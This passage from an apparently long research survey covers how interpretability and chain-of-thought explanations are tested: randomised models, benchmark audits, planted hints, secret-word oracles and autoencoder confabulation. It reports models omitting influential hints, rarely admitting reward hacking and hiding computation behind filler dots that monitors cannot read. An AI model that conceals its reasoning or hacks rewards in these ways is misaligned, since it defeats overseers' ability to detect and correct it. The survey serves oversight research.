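That objection limits what the checks have established so far, but it doesn't rule out better checks. Šekrst and Geld themselves propose one that wouldn't require knowing the truth in advance. An investigator edits one claim in a description and sees whether the rebuilt activation changes. If it does, the investigator adds the difference to the model's own activation and observes what the model does. A hidden goal should affect behaviour, so a claim about one could fail this test. The test might not settle whether "belief" or "goal" is the right word for what the activation holds, though an overseer may care more about the behaviour than the word. Until a claim has passed,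 Šekrst and Geld would mark it as a hypothesis and list it separately from the content that the reconstruction score supports.

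## Tests that replace the model or the explanation with noise

Nobody knows a trained model's real reasons in advance, so it is hard to check an explanation against them directly. Many researchers instead replace the trained model, the learned features or the text of an explanation with something random, then rerun the same explanation method or scoring test. If the new explanation looks the same or scores just as well, the original's appearance or score was not evidence that it was faithful.

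An explanation that fails such a test can still be true. Someone who says "the model relied on the dog" without examining the model may well be right, because most dog classifiers rely on the dog. But if they would say this about any model, their explanation can't help an overseer find a classifier that relies on the grass instead.

Passing is also weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. A heat map drawn from random numbers, with the network's weights as the seed, would explain nothing about the network but would still pass, because it would change completely whenever the weights changed.

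### Attribution maps

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) made randomisation a standard test for attribution maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random values one layer at a time, starting nearest the output, and redrew the maps at each step. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, and compared their maps with those from normally trained networks.

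Plain gradient maps changed substantially in both tests, as did maps from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to highlight regions of the image. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU on the way back. Its maps barely changed, even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using a trained model. Maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, also barely changed.

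Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of layers, but the signs of the scores became unrelated to the original ones almost immediately. With a black baseline, black pixels score zero whatever the weights are, because they match the baseline, so the input image stays visible in the map. The map did contain information about the model, but a person looking only at brightness could easily miss it.

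*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) reports two faults in the test. The first is that common similarity measures favor noisy maps. Two unrelated maps of noise have almost no similarity, so a method that produced only noise would get an excellent result. Gradients in ReLU networks are noisy, which may be part of why they passed.

The other fault is that randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the flat surface of a lake, no later layer can respond to it, whether its weights are learned or random. A faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation, so the two maps should be somewhat similar.

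Binder and colleagues also found that guided backpropagation was better than gradients or integrated gradients at identifying the regions that changed the output when blurred. In a photograph of a single object, most classifiers depend on that object, so a map that outlines it will often be right whichever classifier it is meant to explain. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with more than one object, where only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this test because it highlighted the right object and gave a visibly different map for a random network. The 2018 result therefore shows that guided backpropagation's maps of ordinary photographs give little information about the particular model, but it doesn't show that this is true for all images.

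*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) revised the test in two ways. The first averages the maps over 50 noisy copies of an image before comparing them, which removes some of the advantage that speckled maps have. Gradient methods did worse under this version. The second randomises the whole network and measures whether the map becomes more disordered, so it doesn't need a measure of similarity. Across four combinations of network and dataset, none of ten methods was consistently best, and no method's maps became as disordered as random scores would be.

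Researchers still use the original test, but with changes. *Playing the network backward* (2026) drops one of the similarity measures that Binder and colleagues criticised, and notes that a map can be sensitive to the weights without being faithful. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the 2018 checks necessary but not sufficient. Given the lake example, even "necessary" seems too strong unless the whole network is randomised.

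### SAE features from random networks

An SAE can be tested the same way, by training it on an untrained network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They made copies of each model with random weights that had the same average and spread as the learned ones, then trained SAEs on the activations of the original models and the copies.

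They sampled 100 features from each SAE and had a language model label them. They scored each label with fuzzing, in which a language model sees the label and passages with certain tokens marked, then judges whether the marked tokens fit the label.

For the largest model, the scores from the trained and random networks overlapped. For the smallest, the random networks scored lower, which agrees with an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues on a one-layer model. The scores fell almost to chance when Heap and colleagues gave a trained network fresh random numbers in place of each token, so high scores were not guaranteed.

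A random network can score well because it still passes on information about its input words. A feature that fires on "dog" in such a network is real, and the label "dog" is correct. Heap and colleagues accept that the SAE may be faithfully describing this simple computation. But the score doesn't distinguish such a feature from one the model learned to build and use, and an overseer usually wants to know about the learned features.

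Another measurement did distinguish trained networks from random ones. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while features in random networks mostly still responded to only one or a few. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier work on chess, in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update* says that several interpretability researchers accept the result on language models but attribute part of it to the labelling pipeline. These points support SAEs more than they support the usual label scores.

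### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE. They began with artificial activations whose true features they knew. Each activation was a list of 100 numbers, made by adding about 20 directions from a fixed set of 3,200. They trained SAEs with 3,200 features, about 20 of them active at a time, so a perfect SAE could have recovered all 3,200 directions.

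In the more realistic version of this experiment, some directions were much more common than others. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, while TopK recovered 43%. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200 while explaining about 67% of the variance. Very different dictionaries can rebuild the same activations almost equally well when there are so many directions in so few dimensions.

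The SAEs recovered the most common directions and missed nearly all the rare ones. Frequencies ranged from about one activation in 16 to three in a million, so the most common 8% of directions accounted for about 55% of all activity. The SAEs therefore captured more of the activity than a recovery rate of 7–9% suggests. This doesn't help someone looking for a rare behaviour, such as deception in a normally honest model.

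For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues used Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They compared ordinary SAEs with three partly random versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** the feature directions stay random, and training determines only when each feature fires.
- **Frozen encoder:** the weights that decide which text triggers each feature stay random, and training determines the directions and a threshold for firing.
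- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start out random and can move, but only while their cosine similarity to the starting direction is at least 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle).

The evaluation included three tests besides reconstruction. The interpretability score measures how accurately a language model can use a feature's label to predict whether the feature fires in a passage. Sparse probing measures how well a single feature detects a concept such as sentiment, where guessing scores 0.50. Causal editing swaps feature values to change one fact, such as which country Paris is in, and checks whether related facts stay the same.

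The best random baselines nearly matched the trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. The results for the BatchTopK design show that the baseline scores for sparse probing and causal editing come from different baselines.

| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
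| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start can have a similarity of 0.6 to a concept at a right angle to that start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Training can therefore add a substantial learned component to every direction. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which leaves room for a similarity of only about 0.3. The causal editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68, so the extra freedom under the 0.8 limit explains only part of the decoder's good result.

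Fully random directions did much worse on causal editing, scoring 0.55. The score averages how often an edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts unchanged, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. The trained SAE was clearly better than the frozen decoder on this test.

Across three layers from two language models, trained SAEs beat the partly random versions by a statistically significant margin in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 comparisons of sparse probing and 20 of 30 comparisons of causal editing. SAEs therefore do learn something. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs rather than of SAEs themselves. They did not test transcoders, the related networks used to make the graph of Claude's addition.

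### Are the SAE benchmarks reliable?

A small gap between trained and random SAEs could mean that training adds little or that the tests measure poorly. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six measures from SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests. It repeated each measure with different random seeds, tracked the scores as SAEs trained, and checked some measures on artificial activations, where the correct answers are known.

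Two measures failed badly. Targeted probe perturbation deletes features and checks whether this damages the detection of one concept more than related ones. Spurious correlation removal deletes features to remove a deliberately introduced bias from a classifier. With 500 features deleted, both scores fell as the SAE trained, as though training made it worse. Even at the usual setting for spurious correlation removal, a perfect SAE, built from the true directions, scored below 11 of 35 trained ones.

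Sparse probing did better: with one feature per concept, its scores correlated at 0.70 with how closely the SAE's directions matched the true ones. For concepts outside the part of the dictionary that the SAE was expected to learn, the correlation was about zero, as it should be. The most reliable measure was a version of sparse probing that used 113 datasets instead of 5, but even this version did not separate similar SAEs well.

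By Chanin's figures, two single runs of sparse probing with the usual 5 datasets and one feature per concept must differ by about 0.035 before the difference is reliable. The gap between the trained SAE and the best random baseline was only 0.03, which in a single run could easily be noise. The near-match is therefore partly due to the test's limited ability to detect small differences, which improves when results are averaged over several runs.

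The interpretability score is harder to defend this way because its threshold is about 0.016. Chanin also could not compare the score with the ground truth, because artificial activations have no text for a language model to label.

### Scoring labels without reading them

A test of labels is useful only if a bad label lowers the score. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, checked this by corrupting the data that records which inputs contain a concept. In one check they randomly removed many of the correct records, and in the other they added false ones. Several widely used scores hardly changed.

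A good score for a neuron's label has to penalise labels that are too broad and labels that are too narrow. If a neuron responds only to dogs, checking only whether its strongest activations come from inputs matching the label would give full marks to "animals", which is too broad, while checking only whether inputs matching the label activate the neuron would give full marks to "poodles", which is too narrow.

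Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, used stored results from Neuronpedia, a public website for SAE features, to test whether it was possible to do well at fuzzing without seeing the label. The site's software marked an average of 1.9 tokens in passages where the feature fired and 3.6 in passages where it didn't. Across 1,001 runs on GPT-2 features, a rule that counted marks reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the labels. The rule needed to know how many marks the non-firing passages had, but a version without this information still beat the language models on 500 new features, by 0.902 to 0.844.

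The language models had not necessarily used this shortcut. When Chen made the marks uninformative, the counting rule fell to chance, but the accuracy of one model, Llama 3.1 70B, changed by only 0.001. Heap and colleagues also used fuzzing, so their random networks may have scored high because the labels were correct, even though the features were simple.

Shuffling the labels gave a more encouraging result. Chen showed a commercial model new passages that didn't reveal where a feature would fire and had it use the feature's label to predict the activation at each token. The predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the true activations when the labels were right and 0.013 when they were shuffled, so the labels contained real information about their features.

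Chen found no evidence that the shortcuts had changed published rankings of features or dictionaries. But his test for such changes never detected a shortcut he had planted in half of a set of features, so it could easily have missed a real effect. He recommends reporting every label's score alongside the best score possible without the label. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) assess features without writing labels, because a poor label can make an interpretable feature look bad.

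A similar baseline is useful for natural language autoencoders. In Fraser-Taliente et al., training on ordinary summaries of the source text already gave about half of the final variance explained, which makes the final score less impressive than it would be against a baseline of zero.

### Filler and corrupted reasoning

We would learn little about a language model's chain of thought by randomising its weights, because the model would write gibberish. Researchers have instead replaced the reasoning text. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained small language models on artificial problems, such as deciding whether any three items in a list add up to zero. The models could not solve the harder problems when they had to answer immediately, but after suitable training they could if they first produced a row of dots.

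The dots contain no information about the problem, but each one gives the network another position at which to compute. The network can check different combinations of numbers at different positions and collect the results at the final one, while a monitor reading the text would see only dots.

Dots let the model do more hidden computation in parallel, but they don't allow a longer sequence of dependent steps. A dot is the same whatever the network computed, so unlike a written intermediate result, it gives the next pass nothing to build on. This limit is compatible with Emmons and colleagues' argument that there are tasks a model can't do without writing.

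The models also had difficulty learning to use the dots. Training on the dots alone did not work, so Pfau and colleagues had to include examples with written steps that could be done in parallel. The experiment shows that hidden computation behind meaningless text is possible, but it does not show that ordinary training produces it.

In *Beyond Semantics*, Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) corrupted the reasoning during training. They trained language models from scratch to find paths through mazes, using traces that listed the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm. A program could therefore check whether the steps a model wrote were valid. Models trained on correct traces often reached a correct path after writing an invalid trace.

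The researchers then paired each maze with a trace from a different maze. Models trained on these irrelevant traces found correct paths about as often as models trained on the correct traces, and sometimes did better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. So an improvement from training on reasoning traces doesn't prove that the model follows the reasoning in them, and a correct answer doesn't prove that the written steps are valid. But a model trained on correct traces may still use what it writes, because the two models may have learned to solve mazes in different ways.

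These results may not apply to frontier models, the most capable ones. The small models learned a single task in a format that the experimenters chose, and no earlier training had given meaning to the words in their traces. A frontier model first learns from a vast amount of human writing, in which "so the total is 15" usually refers to a total of 15. When it later learns to reason at length, using those meanings may be easier than developing a hidden method. Its tasks are also more varied, and many may need long sequences of steps that dots can't replace.

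Larger models may not need reasoning text on tasks that a small model could solve only by writing it. Further training that rewards only correct answers doesn't directly reward keeping the text meaningful. The small experiments show that reasoning text can be useful even when it is empty or wrong, but they can't show how often this happens in a frontier model.

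## Tests with a known right answer

Tests with noise can show that an explanation has little to do with the model, but not that it is correct. To check correctness, researchers need to know at least one fact about the model's computation in advance, so they often create one, for example by putting a hint in a question or training a model to keep a word secret. They confirm that the hint or secret affects the model's behaviour, usually by comparing behaviour with and without it, and then look for it in the explanation.

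The comparison matters because a model can ignore a hint, in which case a faithful explanation shouldn't give the hint as a reason. Even so, a good result shows only that the explanation can reveal the kind of thing researchers thought to plant, and the rest of the explanation could still be wrong.

### Hints that change the answer

Turpin and colleagues applied this design to chains of thought in 2023. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added misleading cues to prompts, such as a suggested answer attributed to an authority. The cues systematically changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning never mentioned them.

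Reasoning models, which include many newer models, are trained by reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought before answering. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two of them by putting six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions. By Young's account, when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that acknowledged it, so a long explanation isn't necessarily faithful.

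Models without this training seem to do worse. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reports that reasoning models mention cues significantly more often than other models, across several types of cue. It suggests that training with rule-based rewards encourages faithfulness, but this is a hypothesis, since developers haven't documented how they trained all of these models.

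The most worrying result from Chen and colleagues is that models rarely disclose reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the task properly. When reinforcement learning led models to use hints more, they still mentioned using them less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the hint experiment on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. He took 498 questions from two standard tests, one covering 57 academic subjects and the other graduate-level science. Each model answered each question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to the hinted answer. A judge then decided whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint.

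Hints in the text changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged the hints in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was only weakly related to model size. For example, QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think both have 32 billion parameters, but their rates were 56% and 81%.

DeepSeek-R1's admission rate was 74.8%, almost twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young offers three likely reasons: his hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since the earlier test, and his judge applied a broader definition of acknowledgement. An admission rate therefore depends on the experiment as much as on the model.

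The choice of judge alone makes a large difference. Young mainly used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. His second method first searched for telltale phrases, such as a mention of the professor, and counted any match as an acknowledgement. Three language models then voted on the remaining cases.

| Hint | Changed answers | Acknowledged (Claude Sonnet 4) | Acknowledged (phrase search, then vote) |
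|---|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags around the question contain an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's opinion has the highest rate under one method and the second lowest under the other. A likely explanation is that a model can write that a professor favours D and that it will work the problem out itself, then arrive at D. The phrase search would count this as an acknowledgement, even though the model's account of why it chose D is false. In a companion study, Young found that judging methods agreed on these cases barely more often than chance. He also cites Parcalabescu and Frank, who found that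 measures of faithfulness diverged on the same data.

How often a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the kind of hint. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2%. Someone who tested only harmful hints would conclude that the model's reasoning was almost completely open.

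Models acknowledge the hint far less often in their final answers than in their reasoning, so users who can't see the reasoning miss most of the admissions. In a rougher comparison based on keywords, Young found some acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its reasoning and in none of its answers.

### Did the hint matter enough to mention?

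A common objection is that an unmentioned hint may have played only a small part in the model's answer. Suppose a model gives B a slightly higher probability than D. A weak hint towards D could then change its answer to D, even though most of the reasons for that answer have nothing to do with the hint. A chain of thought that gave only those reasons would be incomplete, but it would still describe most of what led to the answer.

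Some of the cases may not involve the hint. One of Young's six hints added no text and only moved the target answer to the top of the list. The model switched to the target in 186 of about 6,000 runs, and some of those switches may have been chance. If chance also produced 186 switches when the prompt cited the model's supposed earlier answer, over a quarter of those 650 cases would have nothing to do with the hint. The earlier-answer hint had the smallest effect of the five in the table and the lowest acknowledgement rate under Claude Sonnet 4, as we would expect if some of its cases were chance.

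But the objection can't explain all of the omissions. DeepSeek-R1 answered about 87% of the questions correctly without a hint, yet hints moved it to a particular wrong answer in 41% of runs. Most of those changes probably replaced a right answer, and a hint that does this is hard to call a minor influence. The objection is even weaker for reward hacking, where training had made the models use the hints more.

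A better experiment would run each question many times with and without the hint to measure how much the hint changes the probability of each answer. Researchers could then check whether models mention strong influences more often than weak ones. Even a small influence can be important. For example, a loan applicant would want to know if their surname had changed the outcome of a close decision, however many other factors contributed. When a model omits an influence, a monitor may still detect bad behaviour from other parts of the reasoning.

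### Contradictions without a planted hint

Planted hints are artificial, and models may respond to them differently than to influences in ordinary use. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) instead used pairs of ordinary questions, asking separately whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. The right answer to exactly one of them is yes. A model that keeps giving the same answer to both can't be following one stable rule, whatever reasoning it gives.

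For example, when asked whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no in 198 of 200 runs. In one of those runs, it explained that a place in the Northern Hemisphere can't be south of a place in the Southern Hemisphere. By the same rule, it should have answered yes when asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, but it answered no in 126 of 200 runs. This time it argued that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents. Someone who read only one of these explanations would have little reason to suspect that the model was leaning towards no from the start.

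Arcuschin and colleagues tested 15 models on 4,834 pairs, with ten responses to each question. To exclude random mistakes, they counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Across all questions of that type, such as which of two books is longer, the model leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 points.
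- The question it got wrong more often was the one whose right answer went against that lean.

OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13.5%, followed by Claude 3.5 Haiku at 7.4%. Reasoning models had much lower rates. DeepSeek-R1's was 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet contradicted itself in this way on 2 pairs (0.04%) when it could think for up to 1,024 tokens. Its rate rose slightly when the limit was 64,000 tokens. On some questions, it declined to answer for lack of information with the lower limit but invented reasons for a yes or a no with the higher one.

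These percentages measure something different from those in the hint experiments, which look far worse. Chen and colleagues counted omissions among answers that a hint had changed, whereas Arcuschin and colleagues counted contradictions among all pairs, including the great majority where no bias changed the answer. A model that is rarely biased could therefore have a very low rate on the second measure even if its explanations never mentioned a bias when there was one.

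The contradictions could also arise from faithful reasoning. Different wording may lead the model to recall different facts, so it may actually use one release date for a film in the first question and another in the second. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but give two reasons to doubt that it explains all the contradictions. The facts change in a systematic direction that supports the favoured answer, and a probe (a small classifier trained to detect a property from activations) could partly detect the bias before the model had written any reasoning. The researchers describe this evidence as preliminary.

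Consistent answers don't prove that the reasoning is faithful either. Claude's false account of carrying the 1 would pass a test of this kind.

Arcuschin and colleagues found a different fault in answers to hard mathematics problems. Models sometimes made an illogical jump to the correct answer and presented it as a proof. When the researchers showed a model the same step in a separate run, the model classified it as illogical.

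### Shortcuts in images

For attribution maps, the equivalent of a hint is a shortcut in the training images. A researcher could add a small mark to the corner of every dog photograph and train a classifier with them. The classifier could learn from either the dog or the mark, so the researcher would then test it on dog photographs without the mark. If it stops recognising dogs, it was relying on the mark, and a faithful map of a marked photograph should highlight that corner.

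*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* includes a test with several objects and a known right answer, which guided backpropagation passed. The researchers knew which object to look for, but an overseer who doesn't know about a model's shortcut has to notice an odd bright patch in the saliency map and understand what it means.

Some shortcuts are also spread over the whole image, such as a slight blur or yellow tint in every dog photograph. Because the tint covers the dog too, an explanation that highlights the dog could come from a classifier that learned to recognise dogs or from one that learned to recognise the tint.

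### Secret words

Researchers test activation verbalisers with secrets that appear nowhere in the text. Karvonen and colleagues used 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each trained to give clues to a different secret word without saying it. They ran each version on prompts that didn't contain its word, gave the activations to an oracle and asked it to name the word.

The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. It also did better than those earlier methods at identifying a user's gender when the model had learned to conceal it, and at finding instructions hidden in code (59% against 52%). On one of the three tasks, though, the best method overall was to have the model continue a text beginning with words like "The secret is", which doesn't require looking inside the model.

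The test is useful because summarising the prompt doesn't help an oracle answer correctly. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, point out that an oracle's input would be the same for all 20 words without the activations, so it couldn't be right more than 5% of the time. Any accuracy above 5% has to come from the activations.

An overseer also needs to know when to trust an oracle's answers. Torrielli and colleagues tested four oracles on 6,000 samples each and compared several ways to measure confidence. The simplest was to ask the oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Another was to sample 20 answers and count how many agreed. They also gave the oracle the list of 20 possible words and calculated the probability it assigned to each.

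The last three columns of the table show how often a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Confidence assigned at random would score 0.50.

| Oracle for | Correct without a list | Correct with a list | Stated confidence | Agreement of 20 answers | Probability from the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
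| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The oracles' stated confidence made their answers more plausible but didn't indicate whether they were right. The Gemma 2 9B oracle gave a confidence of 100 almost every time, and the Qwen3.6-27B oracle gave higher confidence on average when it was wrong. It gave 100% confidence to two different answers about the secret word "blue", only one of which was right. When confidence was measured by agreement among 20 answers instead, the right answer got 75% and the wrong one 10%.

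The oracles also had information that their free answers left out. Most of their mistakes in those answers were generic words such as "secret" or "password", or no answer at all. With the list, they found the right word in a third to a half of these cases. But someone looking for an unknown hidden goal has no such list, and if they make one that leaves out the right answer, this method will still pick a wrong one.

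The oracle's accuracy also depended on which layer the activations came from. For Qwen3.6-27B, it was right 41% of the time with activations from three-quarters of the way through the model, but only 6% of the time with activations from the middle. An auditor who used only activations from the middle could easily conclude that the model had no secret.

### An oracle that learns not to report

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on the particular model an auditor suspects can backfire. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book), then trained some oracles on activations from the original model and others on activations from these versions.

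The clearest results come from models that gave clues to their secret word and whose only extra training was this game. An oracle trained on the original model named the secret word 94% of the time. The rate was 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret word and 35% for oracles trained on a model with the same one. Each oracle tended to be worst at naming the secret word of the model it was trained on.

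The 94% is much higher than the accuracy in the other secret-word tests, probably because these secrets were easier to find. Training a model on one narrow task can leave obvious traces in its activations, which is why Karvonen and colleagues made ordinary conversation 90% of the training data for their models trained to keep a secret. Some of the activations here also came from replies in which the model was giving clues, so an oracle could have guessed the word from the clues.

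Even when an oracle didn't name the secret, a probe could identify it from the oracle's own activations with accuracy well above the 20% expected by chance, so the oracles hadn't simply lost the information. Bersia and Gaintseva also trained a model to hide both "leaf" and "moon". The oracle trained on the leaf model usually missed "leaf" but gave a high probability to "moon", and the oracle trained on the moon model did the reverse.

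The secret was present throughout the oracle's training but was never the answer to a question, so the oracle may have learned to treat it as background. If so, a goal that affects everything a model does would be especially easy to miss. The evidence is limited to five words and one small base model, and the effect was weaker for models trained to refuse to discuss their secret. Even so, the result means that an oracle's failure to report something is poor evidence that it is absent, especially if the oracle was trained using the model under investigation.

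### Whose knowledge is it?

A verbaliser is a language model with its own knowledge. If it receives an activation that suggests France and produces a description that mentions Paris, Paris may have come from the activation or from the verbaliser. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Millicent Li and colleagues which found that descriptions can reflect the verbaliser's own knowledge.

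Secret words avoid much of this problem because general knowledge can't reveal which of 20 words a model is hiding. But general knowledge can help answer most questions in an audit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a verbaliser could infer more than the activation contains and describe structure that isn't there. A probe or an SAE performs much simpler operations, so it presumably has less scope to do this.

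They think questions make the problem worse, because the wording of a question suggests an answer. In one of their tests, a model gave a poor answer to a request about bypassing electronic locks. When asked why, an oracle gave a made-up story about a memorable brand name. Simple changes in wording also changed their oracles' scores by up to 10%. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) receive no question, so if one mentions a user's native language, that is better evidence than an oracle answering yes when asked about it.

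But an NLA's descriptions also depend on how its training began. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites an experiment by Zhang and Turner in which one NLA started from ordinary descriptions and another from implausible ones. After training, the two rebuilt activations about equally well, explaining 0.70 and 0.68 of the variance, but a judge found 7.6% of the first NLA's claims plausible and 0.7% of the second's. Much of that difference must therefore have come from how they started.

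### Checking a description against the text

Many of an NLA's claims are about the text the model was reading, so anyone with the text can check them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the NLA of Claude Opus 4.6 this way. They had a smaller Claude model split each description into claims, sort the claims by specificity, and compare them with the text.

Claims about the theme were right more often than claims about details such as names or quotations, and most false claims were at least related to the text.

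The researchers also produced a description for each of the last ten tokens of a text and found that claims which appeared in several descriptions were more likely to be true. Checking for repetition can't catch every error, because neighbouring activations are similar and could lead a verbaliser to repeat the same mistake.

The rate of false claims was substantial. As mentioned earlier, it stayed roughly flat during training, while the quality of the writing steadily declined.

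Lek and colleagues measured the problem in the four NLAs that Anthropic has released for open models. A language model classified between 76% and 93% of the NLAs' claims as unsupported or contradicted by the text. These claims took up more than half of the words in the descriptions.

One source text gave a singer's stage name as Jonn Hart and his real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA correctly described a passage about someone's real name, but called him Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell, so a reader could learn the topic from the description but not the singer's name.

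The descriptions are still informative. A language model that saw only a description picked the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time. It also correctly answered 79–86% of questions about properties such as topic, sentiment and tense. An overseer could therefore use an NLA to find passages that deserve attention, but shouldn't quote details from its descriptions as evidence.

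A claim that the text doesn't support may still be true of the activation. A language model's activations help it predict what comes next, so a description might correctly report a word that the model expects but that isn't in the text yet. This could explain some of the unsupported claims, but it is unlikely to explain three different names for one singer.

Lek and colleagues also trained new NLAs on three open models, using the same method. As the reconstructions improved, unsupported content increased by up to 11 percentage points. This differs from the flat rate for Claude, perhaps because the models and judges were different. Neither experiment gives reason to expect better reconstruction to make the claims more accurate.

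Denamganaï tested whether readers could use the descriptions to tell a true account of a conversation from a false one. Each false account changed one or two claims, for instance turning a story about shifting between realities into one about time travel. A language model that read an NLA's description of Qwen2.5-7B ranked the true account above a false one 61.5% of the time. It did so 56.3% of the time when given the description of a different conversation, which is above chance because the accounts themselves gave some clues. It was right 99.9% of the time when given the conversation itself. Descriptions of Gemma 3 12B helped about twice as much, but closed only about a quarter of the gap to a perfect score.

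The same readers were much better at recognising which conversation a description came from, scoring 85.7% for Qwen. This fits NLA training, which never requires a description to rule out a similar but false account.

### Claims about the model's thinking

None of these checks covers the claims that matter most for oversight. A reader can check the text for a mention of a particular king, but can't use it to check whether the model suspects a test or plans to deceive its user. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that their results on confabulation apply only to claims about the text. Claims about the model's thinking could be more or less reliable, and we can't infer which from the error rate for claims about the text.

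Planted hints can test one such claim, that a hint caused an answer. Denamganaï gave Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B multiple-choice questions with four of the hints that Chen and colleagues had used. The models answered with a single letter and no chain of thought. In some prompts the hint changed the answer, and in others it pointed to the answer the model would have given anyway. In both cases the text contains a hint followed by the hinted letter, so only a separate run without the hint can show whether the hint changed the answer.

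The activations contained relevant information. A probe on the activations just before the answer could distinguish the two kinds of case, with a score of about 0.73 for Qwen and between 0.76 and 0.87 for Gemma (0.5 is chance). But none of the 465 descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. They described the question, its topic and the fact that an answer was due. Giving monitors these descriptions instead of unrelated ones closed at most 8% of the gap to a perfect score.

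The hints that changed answers always pointed to wrong options, while the others usually pointed to right ones, so someone who knew the right answers could guess which hints had mattered. Denamganaï ruled this out by using only cases in which every hint was wrong, and the monitors still did poorly.

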